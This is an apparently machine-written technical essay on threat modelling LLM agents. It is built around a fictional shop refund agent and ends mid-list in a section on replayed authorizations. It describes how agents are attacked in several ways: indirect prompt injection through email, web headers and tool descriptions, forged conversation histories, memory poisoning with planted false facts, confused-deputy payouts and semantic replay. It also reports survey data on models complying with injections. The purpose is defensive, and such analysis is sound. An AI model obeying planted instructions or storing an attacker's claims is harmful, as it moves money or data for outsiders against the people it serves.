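# Threat modelling and adversarial testing of LLM agent systems: untrusted input, replayed requests and restricted material in the model's context

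## What a threat model of an agent system contains

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a system, who or what could cause it, and what people assume when they call the system secure. An agent system is a large language model (LLM) plus the software, tools, memory and credentials through which it reads and acts. A model alone only turns text into more text, but an agent system can open mail, query a database or pay out money, so bad text can lead to a bad action. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 247 papers on the security of these systems and models their security as an interaction of information flow (what the model reads), delegated authority (what it may do on someone's behalf) and persistent state (what the system keeps afterwards).

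Untrusted text can reach the model, which may then follow instructions that an outsider planted in the text. A request, an approval or a saved result can take effect again after its legitimate use. The model can also receive material that the user or the company hosting the model is not authorized to see, or that is not authorized for the task. Finding where these failures can happen in a given system requires knowing the order of its operations.

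### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. Other agents differ in the details and share the outline:

1. A user makes a request.
2. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles the *model-facing context*: all the text and other data that the model receives for one call, whatever the source. Codex puts in general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of file and network permissions, the user's standing instructions from several places, the current folder and, last, the request.
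3. The model generates output. This is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with.
4. The harness executes the tool call.
5. The harness appends the call and its result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model produces a message in place of a tool call.

The model can act only through step 4, where ordinary code can inspect and refuse each call, such as one that changes a file or triggers a payment. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, therefore treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before execution. The survey places another critical boundary where web pages, uploaded documents and emails enter the context.

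Codex labels each message in the context with a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the message, but the model can fail to follow this guidance. For this reason, *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with built-in policy checks, does not treat natural-language instructions as a reliable security boundary.

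Because of step 5, text that enters the context once goes to the model again at every later call. The context grows by appending, and in Codex each new prompt contains the whole of the old one. In a turn of *n* calls, a tool result that arrives after call *k* reaches the model *n − k* times, so a web page fetched after the third of 40 calls reaches it 37 times. The next turn starts with the same history. When the conversation grows past a threshold, Codex *compacts* it, replacing the list of messages with a shorter one that is meant to preserve what matters. Part of that shorter list is an encrypted item, which a reviewer with only the local logs cannot read. The reviewer can therefore establish that a hostile document entered the conversation without knowing how much of it survived compaction.

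### Memory, retrieval, sub-agents and MCP

Most agent systems draw on more than the current conversation. Memory is text or data that the harness saves outside the model and loads into a later context. Retrieval searches a collection of documents, and the harness then copies the matching passages into the context. A sub-agent is a second agent loop that takes over part of a task and returns a report, which the first model reads much like any other tool result. *AGATE* (2026), a proposal for defending agents while they run, counts prompts, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, files, memory and messages from other agents as parts of the model context. It separates this context from the harness and from the assets on the host machine. *AGATE* judges security by what happens to those assets, and gives no weight to the model's own statement that an action is safe or that somebody approved it.

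Many of the tools arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which Anthropic made popular from November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) sets out the roles. The *host* is the application that coordinates the model and holds the conversation. It creates *clients*, and each client connects to exactly one *server*, a program that offers tools, documents or prompt templates. By design, a server receives only the information it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host. However, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that in practice a client can expose several servers to freely shared messages, even though the servers have no direct connection with one another.

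The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed protocol-level sessions, so each request now carries everything needed to interpret it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, an explicit reference that the model passes back as an argument. If a tool needs the user's confirmation partway through, the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A threat model has to cover both changes, because a value that links one call to the next can now pass through the model's context, and a legitimate exchange can include a deliberately repeated request.

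### Assets, adversaries, boundaries and claims

The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a system, an application or a piece of data. Practitioners often work from the four questions in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*: what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond to those failures, and whether the result is good enough.

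NIST defines an **asset** as anything that has value to an organisation, and ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from a US health agency, repeats that definition. For an agent system, *Agentao* includes credentials, memory, session state, the integrity of tool results, and the logs needed to work out later what happened.

An **adversary** is a person or organisation that does harm or intends to. NIST's *adversary* entry also has a broader sense that includes anyone without authorization to read or change the information, such as a curious employee. Some failures have no adversary. For example, a network timeout can make the harness send a payment twice, which costs as much as a fraud of the same size.

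A **capability** is something the adversary can do, such as write a web page, send an email, read the replies or tamper with a tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position ranges from an outsider who can only place content where the agent may find it, through a legitimate user with limited access, to someone who can compromise a component before it reaches the system. Knowledge ranges from observing inputs and outputs to full access. The goal is to extract data, alter behaviour or disrupt the service. Persistence ranges from a single interaction to a long campaign.

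A **trust boundary** separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The security firm Trail of Bits (2025) draws one wherever a security control gates a connection between components, or should, and groups components with the same boundaries into *trust zones*. This definition includes connections that lack a needed control, which are often the ones worth finding.

A **security claim** is a statement that a test could show to be false. NIST's formal definition, taken from an international standard, requires a true-or-false statement about an unambiguously defined property, under stated conditions. "The payment service executes at most one refund for each staff confirmation" qualifies once its conditions are stated, but "The agent handles refunds safely" is too vague. As Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, claims about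 agents also have to mention context, because the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves. They propose checking four properties: the agent pursues an authorized objective, each action serves that objective, commands come only from authenticated sources, and information flows respect privilege boundaries.

Published threat models differ widely in the conditions they assume. *ATrust* (2026), a defence against injected instructions, assumes that the user, the company running the agent and the outside service providers are all benign, and that the attacker manipulates only what the tools return. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, assumes an adversary who may control the model's output, tool results, generated code, messages between processes and even people's free-text answers. The same defence could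 satisfy its claims under the first set of assumptions and fail under the second, so a security result is very hard to use unless its assumptions are stated.

There is a similar disagreement over the *trusted computing base*, the components whose compromise undermines the security of everything else. *SoK* includes the model's weights and system prompt. *AGATE* lists its policy checks, approval records and evidence store, and describes the model as fallible. I think the two can be reconciled on *SoK*'s own terms, because *SoK* also treats the model's output as untrusted, and weights that nobody has tampered with can still produce a harmful tool call.

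A threat model describes what could fail and under which assumptions. A red-team exercise is an attempt to make the system fail. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated adversarial attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Either can be done without the other. A **pressure test** is an adversarial test that tries to break one stated claim of the threat model. The term is descriptive and doesn't name a standard. According to its *threat modeling* page, Trail of Bits combined threat modelling with adversarial testing in an audit of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and identified four injection techniques that could extract private Gmail data through the browser's assistant.

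### Four trust zones and four flows

Browsers with a built-in agent make a good first case, since they put private accounts and hostile web pages within reach of one model. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides such a browser into four trust zones:

- the **chat context**, meaning the agent loop, the conversation history and local state;
- **third-party servers**, chiefly the model itself when an outside company hosts it;
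- **browsing origins**, the websites the user deals with, each a separate zone with its own private data;
- the **external network**, which includes attackers' websites and malicious documents.

Every tool moves data between zones. The firm sorts the unwanted movements into four classes, three of which correspond to failures that matter for any agent.

| Class | Direction | Typical tool | Corresponding failure |
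|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | Fetches a web page or attaches an untrusted file | Ingress of untrusted content |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origins to chat context, and on to third-party servers | Retrieves personal data or browsing history | Context exposure, if the material is restricted |
| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context to browsing origins | Logs the user in or updates the history | An unwanted change to the user's own accounts or records |
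| CTX_OUT | Chat context to external network | Makes a web request | Outward disclosure, if the material is restricted |

In the right-hand column, INJECTION and CTX_IN both use an *ingress path*, which is any route by which data from outside a trust zone reaches the model-facing context. The problem with the data in INJECTION is who wrote it, while in CTX_IN it is who may read it. A single email can have both problems.

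*Restricted material* is data that a given user, task or model provider is not authorized to receive. *Context exposure* happens when such material enters the context, whether or not it later appears in an answer. If an outside company hosts the model, the data has already left the user's control at that point. *Outward disclosure* happens when the material then leaves the context for a person, service or network with no right to it. An attacker who chains INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT can cause both.

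Trail of Bits built exploits from these classes against several real browsers, so the scheme has practical support. The firm does not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders cannot easily check how far each product was affected. The zones are a simplification, because a zone that holds the user's own data can also contain text written by a stranger. In one demonstration, the hostile text was a direct message on Instagram, where the user had a private account.

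Replay does not fit in the table. Suppose the harness sends a refund request to a payment service and sends it again an hour later. Both requests start in the same zone, cross the same boundary and carry the same data, so a data-flow diagram shows them as one arrow. Only their order in time distinguishes the legitimate first request from the second, which is theft or an accident. A claim about replay must therefore include a count, a deadline or a required state. For example, if authorization *a* permits one refund and *N(a)* is the number of refunds the payment service has executed under *a*, the claim is that *N(a)* ≤ 1 at all times.

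The survey's persistence dimension is related to this but doesn't cover it, because it describes how long the adversary continues the attack, and a replay can consist of a single message resent once. Testing has generally been slow to account for time. Ling and colleagues found that existing benchmarks underrepresent long-running and stateful risks.

### The refund agent

All of these failures are also possible in a smaller system, such as a fictional online shop's refund agent. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders, searches a knowledge base, keeps notes between sessions and issues refunds after a staff member confirms them. The knowledge base holds both public documents, such as the returns policy, and staff-only ones, such as the rules for spotting fraud. An outside company hosts the model.

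A customer emails to say that a kettle arrived broken. The harness puts the email into the context along with the agent's instructions and its saved notes. The model calls the order lookup, and the harness adds the order to the context. The model then searches the knowledge base for the policy on damaged goods and proposes a refund of €40. A staff member sees the order number and the amount and confirms the refund. The refund tool sends the request to the payment service, the harness saves a note about the case, and the customer gets a reply.

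The shop's **assets** are:

- the money, and the credential with which the refund tool can ask for it;
- customers' names, addresses and order histories;
- the staff-only documents;
- the staff confirmations, each of which is good for one refund;
- the notes, since later sessions act on them;
- the logs and the payment records.

Its most likely **adversary** is a dishonest customer, who can send any number of emails, with any content, and read the replies, but cannot see inside the system. A stranger with no order can write to the same inbox. A staff member may be allowed to confirm refunds but not to read other customers' records. Someone who obtains an old credential or a copy of an earlier request can try to reuse it. A tool supplier could turn hostile or be compromised. The shop also has to plan for accidental faults, especially a timeout after which the harness cannot determine whether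 the refund went through.

The **trust boundaries** follow the path of the kettle case:

| Boundary | What crosses it | What could fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox to context | Text by anyone with the address | The model follows instructions in the email |
| Order system and knowledge base to context | Customer records, public and staff-only documents | The search returns material that this case does not permit |
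| Context to model provider | Everything in the context | The provider receives data it has no right to hold |
| Saved notes to a later context | Text from earlier sessions | An outdated or planted note steers a new case |
| Model output to refund tool | A proposed order and amount | The tool acts without a matching confirmation |
| Refund tool to payment service | A request with a credential | One confirmation pays out twice |
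| Context to customer | The reply | The reply contains restricted material |

The shop can use these to write claims that a test could disprove. No refund goes out unless a staff member has confirmed that order and that amount, whatever the email contains. One confirmation produces at most one refund, even after a timeout. No staff-only document enters the model's context while the agent is handling a customer's case.

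The claims assume that the payment service keeps accurate records, that the confirmation screen shows the order and amount the tool will send, and that staff read what they confirm. The threat model excludes attacks on the model's training and theft of its weights, as *Agentao* also does. The assumption about staff is probably the weakest. Trail of Bits expects that people asked by a browser agent to review long material will skim it and accept it blindly. An order number and an amount are much shorter, which helps, but a clerk with two hundred confirmations to make in a morning may not check each one carefully.

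## Ingress: how untrusted content reaches the model

An outsider's text can enter the model-facing context through an email, a web page, a field in a database or the description of a tool. Whether it then does any harm depends on three separate questions:

- **Arrival:** can the text reach the context?
- **Compliance:** does the model treat the text as an instruction?
- **Execution:** does the rest of the system carry out what the model then proposes?

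An ingress path only brings content to the model. *Prompt injection* occurs when the model then follows instructions from somebody who has no authority to give them. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts them in content that the agent reads during its work, such as an email or a web page. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the user may not have to do anything for an indirect injection to happen.

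When a hostile email to the refund agent leads to no refund, a filter may have removed the text, the model may have ignored it, or the refund tool may have rejected the call. The outcome alone doesn't show which happened, but only the tool's rejection would still hold if the attacker found more persuasive wording.

### Why delimiters do not enforce a boundary

The usual first defence is to mark where outside content begins and ends, and to tell the model that everything between the marks is data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, explains that this falls short because an agent keeps all its inputs in a single context, whereas an ordinary program has separate interfaces for different inputs. The model processes the marks as part of the same sequence as everything else. Hostile text can imitate trusted text, or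 draw the model's attention (the mechanism that weights the parts of the input) away from the developer's instructions.

Unlike a database, a language model has no separate channel for untrusted content. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command.

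Training can make a model more likely to respect the marks, but it will still sometimes follow hostile instructions. If each hostile email succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 200 emails, that is about 87%. Real attempts are not fully independent, but a customer who can write to an inbox as often as he likes can keep changing the wording.

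### The paths into the context

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) represents the context at turn *t* as *C(t) = A(H(t), P(t))*, where *A* is the assembly step, *H(t)* is the saved history and *P(t)* is the current prompt with any attached documents and tool outputs. Anyone who can write to an input of *A* can influence the model's response. A reviewer has to list those inputs and find out who can write to each.

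**User text** comes from anyone who can open a session. The reviewer should check what the interface accepts besides typed text, such as files or hidden form fields, and what the user is allowed to do. For example, a customer can request a refund but not approve it.

**Retrieved documents** may come from anyone who contributes to the collection. Wang and colleagues rate them as only partially trusted, but find that most research treats them as trusted. Testers can check who contributes by tracing the collection to its sources, looking in particular for automatic imports from support tickets, uploads or shared folders.

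**Web pages** carry text from their operators and from anyone who can post a comment, a review or a job advertisement. The model may also receive parts that a visitor never sees, including comments in the source code, metadata and the headers that a server sends before the page. Messaging services build link previews from a page's metadata, so an agent that reads the chat can receive the site owner's text without opening the site. The reviewer should find out which version of a page the fetching tool passes on and whether link previews load automatically.

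**Tool results** can contain hostile text even when the tool works perfectly, because an order lookup returns whatever the customer typed into the delivery notes. tianpan.co's *Conversation History Is a Trust Boundary, Not a Text Blob* (2026), a blog post, recommends trusting a company's own tools only as far as those tools clean their inputs. With an outside service, even the operator may not know what the results contain. The reviewer should go through the returned fields and mark those that hold free text from outsiders. (A genuine result can also reach the wrong task, which is a separate failure and needs no hostile author.)

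**Tool descriptions** reach the model before it uses any tool and accompany every later call. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) demonstrated descriptions with planted trigger phrases, which can stay inactive until a particular kind of sensitive data appears in the conversation. The benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) includes a similar case, in which the victim has installed a weather tool with a poisoned description. The supplier can change a tool's description, and so can anyone able to tamper with the supplier's updates. A company can keep a copy of each description it approves and compare it with the current one whenever the tool changes.

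Approving a tool's description does not protect against malicious code inside the tool, which can act without influencing the model's behaviour. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, which are add-ons that users write for some agents.

**Messages from other agents** can contain material from anything those agents have read, so *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) counts handoffs between agents as content that an attacker may control. If a sub-agent reads a hostile page and returns a summary, the receiving model gets only a report from another part of its own system. The model's earlier replies pose the same problem, since they may quote or paraphrase a poisoned source. The reviewer should check that the system keeps a record of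 the original source with the summary.

Some applications rely on **client-supplied conversation history**, which the user's browser stores and sends back at every turn. The user can add fake model replies and tool results to this history. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites a study by Kaya and colleagues of 17 chatbot plugins that serve more than ten thousand websites. Eight of the plugins sent histories without any protection against tampering, and forged histories made injections succeed three to eight times as often.

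Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an attack on a fictional travel agent. The attacker inserts a record of a successful payment into the conversation, and the model issues the ticket. Amit recommends that the booking tool look up the transaction in the database and ignore any record of it in the conversation.

A forged message history can sometimes cause a tool call to run without the model's compliance. *Trusted message history*, in the documentation for the Strands Agents framework, explains that the framework can directly execute a tool call at the end of an untrusted history, even though the model never proposed it. The documentation provides code to strip such calls from the end, and warns that forged results elsewhere in the history still reach the model.

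Promptfoo's *Context Compliance Attack Plugin*, documentation for a testing tool, recommends storing the conversation history on the server, signing each turn and comparing claimed replies with what the system actually produced. These measures protect the stored record, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) showed that ChatGPT and Llama models of the time could treat suitably formatted user text as genuine history. Testers should therefore also try imitation turns inside a single user message.

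### Injections on the public web

Two large scans show how often people have planted such text. Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, a public web archive, each containing two to three billion pages. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

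The real ones Google found included pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some tried to delete the reader's files. Sophistication was low, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so it could have grown from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

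Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Other sources brought the total to 15,387. These counts are lower bounds because the method misses unfamiliar wording, many injections in other languages, and sites that show hostile text only to AI agents.

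Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections in the archive. Many wanted to disrupt scrapers, protect their content or detect bots. Only 13 injections in the whole archive were meant to extract data. Around 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. The most common carrier was the response header, which doesn't appear on the page.

The researchers then tested compliance by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The format made a considerable difference:

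| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Extracting plain text removes the signs that a passage was invisible, so the model receives it as part of the article. But an injection in a header can't reach a model that receives only the extracted text. The low rate for raw responses is partly misleading, because long inputs exceeded some models' limits and those runs produced nothing usable. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still complied with it.

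These summaries came from models without tools, so they provide no evidence about execution. Attackers have, however, tried to steal money through agents that can make payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reported in April that the security firm Forcepoint had found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that in July the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

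The low frequency on the web is some reassurance for an agent that browses widely, but little for the refund agent, because an attacker can write directly to the inbox.

### Memory as delayed ingress

An agent's memory can carry text that arrives today into the context of a different task next month. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can only place content where the agent will read it, with no access to the memory store, the system prompt or the user's messages. To succeed, the content has to cause the agent to write to memory, determine what it writes, and be retrieved in a later session.

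The study identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

1. Text in the context explicitly tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
2. The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as to save important information, and the model judges what qualifies.
3. The harness compacts a long conversation, or closes a session, and saves the summary.
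4. The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

Nine vulnerabilities across three layers make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or track which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where the criteria for saving are vague and the compaction instructions do not distinguish trusted from untrusted sources.

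The other five belong to the system's architecture. Nothing validates an entry after the model decides to store it and before it is written. All sources share one context. An attacker can influence when compaction happens by changing the length of a document. Nobody inspects new skills. An agent that refines its own skills may treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a harmful step becomes more established each time it runs.

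Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, to measure the effects. In each case the agent does a task that involves a planted text. A judge model then compares the memory store with the attacker's intended instruction, and the benchmark poses a related question in a new session to test whether the entry affects the agent's behaviour. The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "acted on" is the share of successful writes that influenced the later session.

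| Planted text | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: written | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for a likely reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that seems worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
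| Invented record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Task that produces a harmful skill | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the chance that a planted text both enters memory and has an effect later. Across the rows, this chance averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so their design must account for most of the difference. HERMES saves more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, and loads saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. The experiment didn't vary these features one at a time, so it can't establish how much each contributes.

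PromptArmor, the best of four filters designed for prompt injection, detected 67.7% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It detected 84.4% of texts with overt signs of an attack and 42.5% of those without, and adapting it to memory poisoning did not improve the overall result. A false statement about a company's network policy can look exactly like a true one, so there may be nothing for a filter to detect. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend controls when the agent writes to memory: narrow rules on what it may store, a record of where each entry came from, and separate treatment of untrusted sources during compaction.

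The rates may not transfer to other systems. The study used one model, and for email, Slack and web browsing it supplied the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent would fetch the text with a tool. A reviewer can still use the channels as a checklist and check, for each one, whether outside text can trigger a write to memory, whether the entry records its source, and whether it loads automatically. Logs also have to be kept as long as the memory is, or nobody will be able to trace a bad decision to the email that caused it.

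### The confused deputy

Once hostile text has reached the model and the model has complied, the attack still depends on whether the agent can execute the requested action. A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority has misled it. An agent with a payment credential can easily become one.

Mellafe Zuvic examined how common frameworks deal with this. He distinguishes a *capability gate*, which determines which tools the model can call, from *per-call authorization*, which determines whether a particular call is allowed with the values it contains. A capability gate may permit the model to change a payout account, and a format check can confirm that the new account number is well formed, but neither establishes whether the account belongs to the merchant or to a thief.

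A review of the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, at fixed versions, found capability gates in all three. None had a deterministic check, on by default, that compared the values in each call with a policy and refused calls that failed.

The practical test replaced the model with a fixed output, a proposal to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, as if an injection had already succeeded. LangChain's normal code executed the change on a simulated payment system, and a companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex. The finding about Stripe's toolkit comes only from reading the public code and doesn't cover checks that Stripe may make on its own servers.

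Mellafe Zuvic then put his own check, ScopeGate, between the model and the tools. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list, any restricted value outside an approved set, any amount above a ceiling, and any call that lacks a required key for recognising repeats. An error also counts as a refusal. ScopeGate refused the identical proposal because the attacker's account was not in the approved set, and the simulated system recorded no change. The operator has to supply the approved set, and the model must not be able to edit it, because an attacker could otherwise get the model to add the attacker's account.

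ScopeGate also refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set and all 29 that an attacking model produced over 40 rounds. The prepared set had exposed an error in an earlier version, which let through an amount that was not a number. The author was testing his own control, and he used only ten legitimate calls, too few to show that it would rarely block real work. He attributes the gap to the frameworks' defaults and does not claim a specific vulnerability in them. Their documentation leaves authorization to the developer.

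The demonstration is narrow but convincing on its main point, because the model's output was the same both times and only the outside check differed. However, the check will still approve an undeserved refund if the account is permitted and the amount is below the ceiling.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a shopping agent reads a kettle brochure that is accurate but omits that the lid tends to break. The brochure isn't a prompt injection, because it contains no instruction, but it has reached the model through an ingress path and may determine what the agent buys.

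Qu and colleagues call the wider problem *judgment manipulation* and propose a condition to rule it out. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the material the agent has to read, and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. They require *J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)* for every addition *δ* that doesn't change the correct answer. Empty praise is such an addition, so it shouldn't affect the decision. But the brochure's true statements about the kettle are relevant and a sensible buyer would take them into account, so the condition doesn't clearly forbid the agent from being swayed by them. The condition also assumes a known correct answer, which a tester can construct for a benchmark but often won't have in practice.

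Controls on tool calls do not help with the brochure either, since the user asked the agent to buy a kettle. A threat model can cover this case with a claim about evidence, such as "the agent never recommends a product based only on the seller's documents". A tester can check this claim against the record of what the agent read.

In the second case, an authenticated employee pastes a supplier's email containing hostile instructions into the chat and asks for a summary. The instructions arrive through the user's channel and the harness labels them as the user's words, but an outsider wrote them. Authentication can't detect this because it identifies only the sender of a message. This case is best classed as indirect prompt injection through user text.

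The answer changes if the employee writes "follow the return instructions in this email". Qu and colleagues count actions that come from outside content as authorized if they are within the scope of what the user delegated. Packing the goods and booking a courier would be within that scope, but changing the supplier's bank details would not.

A system that ignored every instruction in outside content would fail at legitimate work. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress such content, but do poorly on tasks where the agent has to rely on it. The threat model therefore has to state which instructions in outside content the agent is authorised to follow, especially for actions that move money or change permissions.

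### The refund agent's ingress inventory

The shop's agent has more ingress paths than its inbox suggests:

| Path | Who can write to it | What the shop should check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Anyone with the address | The refund tool compares the order and amount with a staff confirmation stored outside the context |
| Attachments and links | The sender, and operators of linked sites | Whether the harness opens them or loads previews, and what text it extracts |
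| Earlier messages quoted in the email | The customer, who can edit the quotation | The harness takes the shop's earlier replies from its own records |
| Order record | The customer, through names and delivery notes, and the courier, through status messages | Which fields contain free text, and whether the agent needs them |
| Knowledge base | Staff, and suppliers if the shop imports their documents | Who can add or edit a document without approval |
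| Tool descriptions | The tools' suppliers | Each description still matches the version the shop approved |
| Saved notes | The agent, under the influence of anything above | Each note records its source, and an outsider's statement can't become a general rule |
| Other agents | Nobody at present | The shop repeats the review before it adds one |

The quoted messages in an email reply are like client-supplied history, because the sender can edit them. A customer replying to the shop can add to the quoted text a promise of a refund that the shop never made.

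The saved notes are the hardest path to secure. Suppose a customer mentions in an email that the shop always adds €15 to the refund when a kettle arrives broken. This is false, but it contains no command, and the agent saves it as a fact about returns. A week later a different customer reports a broken €40 kettle, and the model proposes a €55 refund. The clerk sees an order number and a plausible amount and confirms the refund, so the refund tool finds a matching confirmation and pays. The shop loses €15 even though the claim that no refund goes out without staff confirmation still holds. To prevent this, the shop can use each note only for the customer it came from, take its refund rules only from the knowledge base, and have the refund tool reject any amount above the price of the order.

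## Replay of requests and authorizations

Before a payment service acts, it needs evidence that somebody authorized the request. This evidence is usually a *token*, a string of characters that the service can check. Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. *Token replay* means presenting a credential or authorization token again after its permitted use. An attacker could copy the token from a log, or record a whole request and resend it.

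### The classical remedies

One remedy is a *nonce*, a single-use value. The service stores every nonce it has accepted and refuses any request that repeats one. A second remedy is an expiry time, which makes a stolen token useless after a few minutes. A third is to bind the token to its sender, who must then prove their identity or possession of a secret key, so nobody else can use a copy.

A service can check expiry and binding without remembering earlier requests, so these checks are easy to run on many machines. Only the nonce needs a lasting record. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains why this matters for MCP. When an MCP server needs the user's confirmation partway through a call, it can give the client saved state, which the client sends back with the answer. Without protection, a client could edit that state to show that the user has already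 confirmed. The specification therefore requires a cryptographic check against tampering wherever the state influences authorization.

Körbächer also recommends binding the state to the user and the original request, and making it expire quickly. However, that user can still send the same state twice before it expires. If an operation must happen only once, the server has to record that it has happened.

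All of these remedies protect a particular token, but an agent system can obtain another one. It may retry after a timeout, or make a new plan after an unclear reply and reach the same step again. It may hand the task to a sub-agent after the payment has gone out, or resume after a crash from a state saved before the payment. In each case the harness can obtain a new token with an unused nonce, a valid expiry time and the correct sender, so the repeated request passes the payment service's checks.

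### Malicious replay and benign duplication

A second payment can result from malicious replay, where someone wants the payment made twice, or from benign duplication, where a timeout or restart repeats it unintentionally. The two problems require different controls.

Binding a token to its sender stops a thief from using a copy, but it doesn't prevent duplicate effects when the shop's own harness repeats a request. An *idempotency key*, a stable identifier that the sender attaches to a request, lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and apply the effect only once. However, an attacker who can compose requests can attach a new key to each one. A review therefore has to test both stolen tokens and retries, because a system can pass every test with stolen tokens and still pay twice after a timeout, or handle retries correctly and still accept stolen tokens.

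An attacker who cannot forge a payment may still be able to cause a duplicate by breaking the connection just after a genuine one, so that the harness receives no confirmation and retries it.

### One confirmation, two payments

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give the name *semantic replay* to using one authorization more often than it allows, even when each request carries a fresh token. Their example is a transfer of $500:

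1. The user confirms the transfer once.
2. The issuer, the component that turns approvals into tokens, creates a single-use token *z₁*.
3. The agent presents *z₁*, the transfer succeeds, and *z₁* is now spent.
4. The acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether the transfer went through.
5. The agent proposes the same transfer again. The issuer remembers only that *z₁* is spent, so it creates a fresh token *z₂*.
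6. The agent presents *z₂*, and another $500 leaves the account.

Each token worked only once, as intended. But the system acted twice on one decision by the user, and no component kept a record of that decision.

Xu and colleagues therefore define an authorization without reference to any token, as *α = (σ, eᵤ, b)*. The *action identity* *σ = (Pᵤ, h_c, h_a, R)* consists of the user *Pᵤ*, the operation *h_c*, its complete arguments *h_a* and the resource *R* that it affects. The *confirmation event* *eᵤ* is the record of one decision by an authenticated user about the action shown on the screen. The *budget* *b* is the number of times the action may happen.

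The system records the session, the task and the agent that will carry out the action separately from *σ*, as restrictions on use. If they were part of *σ*, handing the job to a sub-agent would produce a new authorization for the same payment.

For any run of the system, the definition of safety is three bounds:

- *N_issue(α)* ≤ *b*: the system makes at most *b* uses available;
- *N_admit(α)* ≤ *b*: it lets at most *b* of them proceed to execution;
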